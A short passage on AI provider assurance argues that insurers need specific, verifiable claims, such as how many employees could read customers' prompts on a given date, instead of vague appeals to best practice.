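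Vague claims are useless to a reviewer because nobody can show that they are false. If provider A writes that it "follows industry best practice for access control", the insurer could ask for a specific statement instead, such as that 14 employees could read customers' prompts on 1 October 2026, and that provider A will tell the insurer within five working days if the number passes 20. An auditor can check the count against an exported list of permissions in an afternoon.
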